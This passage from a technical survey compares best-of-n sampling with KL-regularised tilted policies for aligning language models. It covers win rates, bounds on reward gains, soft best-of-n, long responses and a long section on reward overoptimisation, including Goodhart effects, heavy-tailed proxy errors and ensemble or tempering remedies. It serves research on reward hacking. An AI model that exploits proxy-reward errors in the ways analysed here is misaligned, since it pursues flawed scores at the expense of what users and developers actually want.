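Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with a filter that accepts any response above a reward threshold. If a fraction w of draws pass, an accepted response beats every draw that would fail and, on average, half of those that would pass, so without ties its win rate is 1 − w/2. The filter wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws. With w = 1/4, it takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But this filter is 1.39 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. A weaker filter at 0.64 nats wins only 74% of the time, so best-of-n has the higher win rate for the same KL divergence.

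### Comparison with the tilted distribution

In the four-response example, best-of-4 and π* at β = 1 are at similar distances from the reference model:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL from π0 | Expected reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.776 |
| π*, β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 0.760 |

The tilted distribution π* has the higher expected reward even though it has moved slightly less, while best-of-4 has the higher win rate. This happens because equal gains in reward can change the chance of winning by different amounts. Replacing A with B or C with D adds one unit of reward, but the first raises the chance of winning from 25% to 65% and the second only from 87.5% to 97.5%. Best-of-4 rarely returns A, while π* puts more probability on D.

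No policy has a higher expected reward than π* at the same KL divergence from the reference model, because such a policy would also have a higher J. Lowering β to about 0.97 gives a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model as best-of-4 and an expected reward of 1.80. The expected reward of best-of-4 is about 0.08 lower. By the identity for J, the KL divergence of best-of-4 from π* at β = 1 is also about 0.08 nats.

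*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) notes that in practice best-of-n often achieves higher reward than models trained with reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. When this happens with the reward that training optimised, the trained model must have fallen short of its optimum, π*.

### Why best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

A response y beats a reference draw with probability (F(y) + F⁻(y))/2, counting ties as half. A policy's win rate is the average of this probability over its responses, so we can treat the probability as a reward. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is then the reference model exponentially tilted by this reward. In the continuous case, the reward equals the rank u, and the ratio of the optimal policy's density to the reference density is proportional to exp(u/β).

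The density ratio for best-of-n is n u^(n−1), or equivalently n exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is also a tilted distribution, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-n as essentially equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward, and concludes that it gives the best possible tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence.

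The result is approximate, because the exact optimum uses u and best-of-n uses log u. But log u is close to u − 1 when u is near 1, and best-of-n mostly returns responses with high ranks. The difference is small even for low n:

| n | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest win rate at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 90.91% | 90.95% |

In the four-response example, the highest possible win rate at best-of-4's divergence is 77.8%, compared with its actual 77.6%.

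Whether this favours best-of-n depends on what the rewards mean. If only their order is reliable, win rate is a sensible goal and best-of-n is close to ideal. But if D is a correct diagnosis and the other three responses are wrong to slightly different degrees, the most important information is how much better D is than the rest. Best-of-n loses this information because it uses only the ranks, while π* depends on the size of the gap between C and D.

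### When the two distributions are equal

Since best-of-n is always a tilted distribution for the reward log u, it equals π* when the actual reward is a rescaled version of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only way the two can be equal when the reward is continuous, so that two draws never tie. If b is the highest possible reward, the condition is

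F(y) = exp[(r(y) − b)/(β(n − 1))]

Best-of-n equals π* only if the shortfall b − r(y) follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1) under the reference model. If the mean shortfall is 3, for example, best-of-4 equals π* at β = 1 and best-of-31 equals π* at β = 0.1. Few reward models are likely to satisfy this condition, because it requires scores near the maximum to be the most common.

With a finite number of responses, the same response can come up twice, which changes the condition slightly. The two policies are then equal if the reward is β log[π_n(y)/π0(y)] plus a constant. Rewards that follow the continuous condition instead make the policies differ, but the difference can be tiny. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely responses whose rewards are β(n − 1) log u plus a constant. For large d, the divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which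 is 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

An exact match is always possible when the reward only marks responses right or wrong. Best-of-n then changes the overall odds of being right but not the proportions within either group, and so does π*. For every n above 1 there is therefore a β that makes the two equal. If the reference model is right with probability p, the required β satisfies

exp(1/β) = [(1 − p)/p] × [1/(1 − p)^n − 1]

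For best-of-4, β is 0.71 when p is 1%, 0.57 when p is 20%, and 0.37 when p is 50%, so a fixed n corresponds to a stronger tilt on easier problems.

In numerical tests with random distributions, Yang and colleagues found only a small divergence between best-of-n and a π* with the same KL budget. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, it never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Their rewards were the log probabilities of a second random distribution, which may be a favourable case. If we make such a distribution by dividing uniform random numbers by their sum, the log probabilities fall below their upper limit by an exponentially distributed amount, exactly as the equality condition requires. Rewards with a different distribution can give a much larger divergence.

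### The ceiling on reward gains

There is a limit to how much expected reward any policy can gain at a given KL divergence. It follows from the identity for J, which implies that J(π) is at most β log Z for every policy. Let μ be the reference model's expected reward, and let E0 be an average over the reference model's responses. Subtracting μ from both sides and rearranging gives

E[r] − μ ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β log E0[exp((r − μ)/β)]

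Now suppose that rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Formally, the logarithm on the right is then at most σ²/(2β²), so the gain is at most β KL + σ²/(2β). This holds for every β, and the best choice, β = σ/√(2 KL), gives

E[r] − μ ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π0))

Mroueh derives this bound and points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. For best-of-n, we can replace the KL divergence with its upper bound, log n − (n − 1)/n. The parameter σ can be larger than the standard deviation. It must be larger in the four-response example, because π* gains 1.01 and the formula allows only 0.91 when σ is the standard deviation.

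If rewards are exactly normally distributed, π* reaches the ceiling and best-of-n comes close. The table below gives rewards in standard deviations. The last column is the KL divergence of best-of-n from the nearest tilted distribution.

| n | KL from π0 | Highest possible gain | Gain of best-of-n | Gap to nearest π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
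| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 0.66 |

Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the possible gain throughout, but its returns diminish quickly. Doubling the gain of best-of-10 takes nearly 600 draws. The gap to π* also widens with n, because the scores of best-of-n responses vary less as n grows. Their standard deviation is about 0.43 at n = 100, while under π* it stays at 1.

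Faria and Smith give an approximate formula for the β that corresponds to a given n, under strong assumptions. With a = √(2 log n) and σ the standard deviation of the reward, it is

β ≈ σ / [a − (log log n + log 4π)/(2a)]

For n = 100 this gives β ≈ 0.42σ. In the bell-curve example from the discussion of rejection sampling, where the maximum score is 5 standard deviations above the mean, an exact sample from π* at that β takes about 8,400 draws on average. Best-of-100 needs far fewer draws because it raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 100, while π* raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses by a factor of about 8,400.

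The limit on improvement is higher when the reference model produces exceptional responses more often than it would under a normal distribution. Mroueh shows that the limit then gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. A reference model that occasionally writes something outstanding can therefore allow more improvement than a consistent one with the same average reward.

### Long responses

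Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and π* become equivalent as responses get longer, in the limited sense that the KL divergence between them, divided by the number of tokens, approaches zero. They assumed that the reference model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum of separate token rewards. For a response of m tokens, they set n = exp(mδ) and chose the π* whose KL divergence from the reference model is δ nats per token.

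The reason is that the best of exp(mδ) draws reaches a reward that a single draw reaches with probability about exp(−mδ). When independent tokens produce a total reward this unlikely, they almost always appear in the proportions that π* would give them. Best-of-n therefore returns responses with nearly the same mix of tokens as responses from π*.

Suppose each token is good or bad with equal probability, and the reward is the number of good tokens. At β = 0.91, π* makes each token good 75% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.131 nats per token from the reference model. To match π*, best-of-n needs n ≈ 4 for 10 tokens, n ≈ 480,000 for 100 tokens and n ≈ 10^57 for 1,000 tokens.

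Even with that many draws, the two distributions may still not be close overall. In this example, best-of-4 is 0.28 nats from π* for 10 tokens, and best-of-480,000 is 0.96 nats from π* for 100 tokens. The gap per token falls from 0.028 to 0.0096 nats, but the total gap more than triples. With 100 tokens, π* usually gives between 66 and 84 good tokens, while best-of-480,000 almost always gives between 71 and 76.

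Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, n still grows exponentially with length, and the gap still vanishes only when measured per token. They present this setting as more practical because real language models condition on earlier text. But the proof relies on the model returning to the same contexts many times over a long response, and a language model that conditions on everything it has written never does. The reward condition also fails for a judge's score of an essay, which isn't a sum of scores for neighbouring words.

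When the reward is a sum over shorter pieces of text, choosing between samples of each piece avoids the need for exponentially many samples. In the example with good and bad tokens, applying best-of-2 to each token makes it good 75% of the time, which exactly matches π*, and a 100-token response takes only 200 token draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this tradeoff and notes that the reward model then has to score every step, which can take a prohibitive amount of compute. A compromise is to choose the best of several continuations after each block of tokens. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches tradeoffs between reward and KL divergence similar to those of best-of-n on whole responses, with n ten times smaller.

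### Soft best-of-n

Developers can control ordinary best-of-n only through n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* adds β as a second setting. Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, then picks one at random, choosing response i with probability

exp(r(y_i)/β) / [exp(r(y_1)/β) + … + exp(r(y_n)/β)]

As β approaches zero, we always select the highest-scoring draw, which is ordinary best-of-n. If β is very large, we select each draw with nearly equal probability, so the output distribution is close to the reference model. If we hold β fixed and increase n, the output distribution approaches π*.

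In the four-response example with n = 4 and β = 1, soft best-of-n returns A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.251, 0.323, 0.287 and 0.139. Its expected reward is 1.31, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.18 nats. The highest expected reward possible at that divergence is 1.32, so soft best-of-4 is close to optimal. Ordinary best-of-4 diverges more from the reference model and gains reward less efficiently.

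The difference can be greater when one response is far better than the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example of three responses with reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-4 achieves only about two-thirds of the gain that its KL divergence allows, because its selection doesn't depend on how much higher the best response's reward is than the second best's. Ordinary best-of-n doesn't approach the optimal tradeoff until n is about 50, while soft best-of-n can stay near it at every n.

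The paper also proves that soft best-of-n approaches π* as n grows, with KL(π*‖π_soft) at most log(1 + V/n). Here V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by the square of its mean. In the four-response example at β = 1, V is 1.64, so the bound is 0.34 nats for n = 4 and 0.016 nats for n = 100. The actual divergence at n = 4 is 0.10 nats.

V can be very large when β is low. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, V can reach about 5,500, and guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats then takes about 550,000 draws. If r_max is known, rejection sampling with the same reward range and β needs at most about 22,000 draws on average for an exact sample.

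With too few draws, soft best-of-n stays closer to the reference model than π* does. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference model is never larger than that of π* at the same β, for any n. They also estimate this divergence by subtracting the entropy of the n selection probabilities from log n. The estimate is zero if all the draws are equally likely to be selected and log n if one is certain to be. Averaged over many batches, the estimate is at least the true divergence of soft best-of-n and exceeds the divergence of π* by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In a numerical search for the worst case, the largest excess was about 0.15 nats.

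Soft best-of-n, like ordinary best-of-n, must generate and score n responses to produce each answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a model to imitate the output of ordinary best-of-n.

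## What happens when the reward is wrong

Most of the comparisons between best-of-n and π* measured each method by the reward it was optimising. In practice that reward is a proxy, and raising it far enough can lower the true reward. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

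Suppose response D in the four-response example confidently states something false. Its proxy reward is still 3, but its true reward is 0. A, B and C keep their rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Probability of D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-6 | 26% | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| Best-of-64 | 96% | 2.96 | 0.08 |
| π*, β = 1 | 29% | 1.76 | 0.88 |
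| π*, β = 0.25 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.11 |

With either method, the true reward rises and then falls below its starting point. The best n is 6 and the best β is close to 1. At these settings best-of-n does better, because it almost never returns A, which is also worthless, while π* still returns A 15% of the time. With other errors in the reward, π* could do better.

### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgements at many levels of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people, and most later work builds on their design. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million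 and 3 billion parameters on most of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

They wrote d for the square root of KL(π‖π0) and found that two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. If the gold reward peaked at best-of-19, for example, the gain would be gone by about best-of-8,100. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Its formula can't be right for very small d, because the slope becomes infinite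 as d approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. Larger proxies overoptimised less, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

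Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold reward then rises by half as much as the proxy reward, however large the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

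The experiment uses the gold model in place of human judgement, so the curves don't include any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. Real overoptimisation could therefore start earlier than it does in these curves.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

PPO ran without a KL penalty in most of these experiments. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run earlier.

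We would expect the result for the proxy reward, because π* has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. The derivation of π* doesn't involve the true reward, so it gives no reason to expect the true reward to improve. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

### Why KL divergence is a poor yardstick

Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, and it also overoptimised at a much higher KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas in unpenalised PPO it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-n therefore looks much more efficient when gold reward is plotted against KL divergence, but the two methods look more alike when it is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger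 gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher.

Changes that don't matter can increase a policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model opens its answers with "Sure" or "Certainly" equally often, and training makes the policy always choose "Sure". This adds 0.69 nats and doesn't affect quality. Twenty such habits add 13.9 nats, which is more than best-of-60,000 sampling adds. A harmful change can also add very little. Raising the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats.

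KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs of a single method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. But a limit of 10 nats has different effects in best-of-n and PPO, so a developer who switches methods has to find the safe range again.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

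DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it overoptimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from the dataset.

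As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With the weakest penalties, most models did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), fitted about equally well, so these results don't favour either of their curves over the other.

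The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust but that the size of the policy made little difference. In DPO the same network serves as both policy and reward model, so these results may not conflict. Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward, β log[π(y)/π0(y)], depended more on answer length in smaller models. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but didn't prevent overoptimisation.

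### Best-of-n when expected reward matters

These experiments don't show whether a better selection rule could avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues study this question through regret, the difference in expected true reward between a good comparison policy and the method being tested. They measure the proxy's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error on responses from the reference model. They also define a coverage number, C, as the density ratio of the comparison policy to the reference model, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy is the reference model conditioned on a property that 5% of responses have, C is 20.

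For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough n, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term, which shrinks as n grows, covers the risk of not drawing a good response, and the second covers the risk of choosing an overrated one. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as a single draw does, so the proxy's mean squared error on the returned responses is at most nε². The average error is therefore at most ε√n.

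Proxies with the same ε can carry very different risks. Suppose one proxy overrates one response in 100 by 0.1, another overrates one in 10,000 by 1, and both are otherwise exact. Both have an ε of 0.01. If the overrated responses have the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one about 63% of the time with the first proxy and 1% of the time with the second. With the second proxy, best-of-10,000 returns a response overrated by 1 about 63% of the time.

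With the best choice of n, the regret of best-of-n is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that for some problems it can't do better. The lowest regret any method can guarantee is proportional to ε√C. If ε is 0.001, then ε^(2/3) is 0.01, so ignoring constants and coverage, the regret of best-of-n can be ten times the lowest that a method can guarantee.

An alternative is to estimate the normalising constant of the optimum for a chi-squared penalty from a batch of n draws, then use rejection sampling to draw from that optimum. For any policy, the average proxy error is at most ε times the square root of the policy's average density ratio. The chi-squared penalty limits this ratio directly, so drawing more samples can't push the true reward below a guaranteed level. With the right β, the sampler's regret is proportional to ε√C, which is the best possible rate. On some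 problems, no value of β gives the tilted distribution π* such a guarantee.

When D is a falsehood, the chi-squared target has a true reward of 1.20 for any β between 0.25 and 0.75. The tilted distribution's true reward never exceeds 0.89.

In experiments, the advantage over best-of-n mostly appeared with weak reward models. Huang and colleagues compared their sampler, with its best β, to best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.

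| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The difference is clear only for the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours the new sampler, because Huang and colleagues tuned its β but fixed n at a value where best-of-n was likely to overoptimise.

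### Best-of-n when win rate matters

Ved Sriraman and Adam Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026). They replace expected reward with win rate, and measure the proxy's error, δ, by how often the proxy disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference responses is better. A disagreement about a tie counts as half.

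They also measure how much of the comparison policy is out of reach. For a number M, let E_M be the total probability that the comparison policy gives to responses in excess of M times their reference probability. If it makes no response more than M times as likely, E_M is zero. For some problems, every method must lose win rate roughly in proportion to

Mδ + E_M

for whichever M makes this sum smallest. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves this up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method can have a much better guarantee. Too large an n still causes overoptimisation, because the limit on the loss includes a term that grows with nδ.

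To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and choosing one at random from the N/M with the highest proxy reward. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the method picks one of the top 100. As N grows, the method approaches a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/M of the reference distribution, so extra draws make the cutoff more precise without making selection stricter. When D is a falsehood, sampling from the top fifth gives a true reward of 1.50, compared with 1.19 for best-of-6. The paper contains no experiments, and developers still have to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where performance at large n isn't a concern.

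The two analyses are compatible because they define loss and proxy accuracy differently. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a breakthrough worth 1,000 points, and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. Returning an answer at the 99th percentile instead of the breakthrough loses more than 999 points of expected reward, but lowers the win rate only from 99.95% to 99%. Huang and colleagues' worst cases for best-of-n depend on large differences in reward among rare responses, which hardly affect win rate.

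An error that is small by one measure can be large by the other. Doubling every reward leaves δ at zero but can make ε large. If most responses have almost equal rewards, tiny errors can put them in the wrong order, which makes δ large while ε stays small. When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal under both analyses.

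Win rate hides rare catastrophic failures, although Sriraman and Block consider it a more natural measure than expected reward when rewards are learned from comparisons. A policy that is slightly better than the reference model 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time wins about 99% of comparisons. This may not matter much for a chatbot's writing style, but expected reward is the safer measure for an agent that can delete files.

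### Heavy-tailed errors

Both analyses assume that the average error is small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

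Suppose a reference response scores above t with probability 1/t². A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and return responses scoring above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This raises the expected proxy reward by at least about 10. Such responses have a reference probability of one in a million, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.08 nats. If the policy instead returns responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 answers, the expected proxy reward still rises by at least about 10, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. If the high scores are all errors, the true reward hardly changes, since almost every answer still comes from the reference distribution. With normally distributed rewards, by contrast, raising the expected reward by 10 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

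In the heavy-tailed case, Z is infinite, so the formula for π* no longer applies and J has no maximum at any β. A real language model has a limited response length and so a finite number of responses, so its rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed. But very high scores on rare responses can have a similar effect. If a one-in-a-million response scored 1,000 and all the others scored close to 0, π* at β = 1 would return it practically every time.

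Training may not find the policies with small KL divergence, because other policies also earn very high proxy rewards. Kwa and colleagues think true reward will probably stay near its starting level if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme instead of improving its ordinary answers.

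Filtering has the same weakness. Suppose that half of all responses have a true reward of 1 and half have −1, and that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. The table gives the average true reward of responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, for three kinds of error.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, 1/t² | Exponential tail | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
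| 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A strict filter selects good responses when the errors in the reward are normally distributed, but when the errors are heavy-tailed, it selects responses with large errors and the average true reward falls back towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normal for one model and ambiguous for the other. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated, but found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and added less than 0.03 to the expected reward.

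The evidence suggests that errors in these reward models have light tails, but light tails alone don't guarantee that a KL penalty leads to high true reward. The proof also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on those answers than on others. Errors that depend on the true reward are consistent with the falling gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Capping the reward rules out the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors, but not the failure caused by this dependence.

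### Choosing the setting on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to measure the true reward on some held-out prompts and stop optimizing where it peaks. This takes fairly little work for best-of-n, because one large batch of scored responses per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. Gao and colleagues did this by weighting each response's true reward by the fraction of all groups of n responses from the batch in which that response has the highest proxy reward.

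But the best n can differ between prompts, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in advance. A value that works well on average can be too high for prompts where the reward model is weak and too low for others.

A larger KL penalty can also prevent overoptimisation, but it can lower the final gold reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop overoptimising, and its final gold reward was then much lower.

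Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If a run covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, where β is their fitted constant. This prediction extrapolates from single runs and assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add up across stages. It must fail once the stages become too short.

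### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, so that an error in one might not appear in the others. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises responses on which the models disagree

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, all three rules for combining reward models' scores improved the final gold reward over the average result for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, but the plain average still overoptimised with noisy labels. In PPO, taking the lowest score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of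 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2.

Five models trained on the same comparisons can also share an error. If the judges preferred long answers, all five models may overrate length, and their agreement would make the scores look more reliable than they are. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors when a group of scorers chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose each scorer is right 84% of the time and the scores follow a normal distribution. Together, five scorers with independent errors are right 98.7% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are right 90.2% of the time, and adding more such scorers cannot raise this above 92.1%. Reward models trained on different data or from different base models may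 therefore help more than extra random seeds.

### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which reduces the influence of the highest score. When D is a falsehood, soft best-of-64 at β = 1 has a true reward of about 0.90, compared with 0.08 for ordinary best-of-64. In this example, soft selection protects against choosing too large an n, but choosing n well works better, since ordinary best-of-6 reaches 1.19 with far fewer draws.

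*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on regret for ordinary and soft best-of-n. The bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the proxy's largest error on any response. The bound for soft best-of-n depends on an average that gives the largest errors less weight, plus a term for not fully maximising the reward. The soft best-of-n bound can be smaller when the largest error is much worse than the typical one, although a smaller bound doesn't guarantee lower regret. Both bounds also grow as the reference probability of the top-scoring responses falls, so they may be too large to be informative for long answers.

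Aminian and colleagues also tested soft selection with a 1-billion-parameter model, using another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. Their analysis suggests that soft selection has no advantage when the reward is accurate.

### Tempering and tilting

Wang and colleagues adjust the weight of the reference model as well as the weight of the reward. In the notation used here, their target is

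π(y) ∝ π0(y)^a exp(r(y)/β)

Raising π0 to the power a is called tempering. With a = 1 the target is π*. A larger a gives more weight to responses that are likely under the reference model, and a = 0 removes the reference model from the target. Tempering is equivalent to adding β(a − 1) log π0(y) to the reward, so when a is above 1, an unlikely response needs a higher reward than it would under π* to be as probable as a likely one.

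When D is a falsehood, setting a = 10 and β = 1/9 gives C a probability of 79%, and the true reward is 1.68. No setting of π* comes near this, because D has the highest score and lowering β eventually favours it. Tempering works here because the overrated response is also the rarest. It would also suppress a response that was rare because it was unusually good, and it greatly reduces variety.

Wang and colleagues choose the weights by maximising the true reward on a small calibration set. In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice science questions about images, guided by an artificial reward with a controlled error rate. They used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. When the reward was accurate, calibration gave the reference model almost no weight. When the reward picked the right answer less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, calibration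 gave it a negative weight, so the reward counted against the answer it favoured. A simpler method, HedgeTune, essentially keeps a at 1 and doesn't allow negative weights. In such cases it ignored the reward and matched the reference model's accuracy of about 63%.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used four small language models to score answers to GSM8K problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and the researchers chose among them using a weighted combination of all four models' log probabilities. They again used 200 problems for calibration. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The best-of-n column shows the most successful of several scoring rules, and the last column shows the result of always choosing the answer with the highest calibrated score.

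| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | Calibrated, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration improved on best-of-n by 1 to 3 points for the three weaker models and made no real difference for the strongest. Much of the improvement over a single sample came from using Phi-3.5-mini as one of the scorers. It received by far the largest weight when Gemma-3-1B or Qwen2-1.5B wrote the answers. A single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was right more often than the best of up to 200 answers from any of the other three.

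## Training a model on its own selected samples

Picking the best of 200 answers takes 200 generations per question. A developer can instead train the model on answers selected this way, then generate one answer per question. The training run also takes compute, so which method uses less in total depends on how many questions the model will receive.

### When training costs less than sampling

Suppose a training run takes as much compute as generating T responses, and one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of n from the reference model. Each question then saves n − 1 generations, so training is cheaper overall once the number of questions exceeds

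T/(n − 1)

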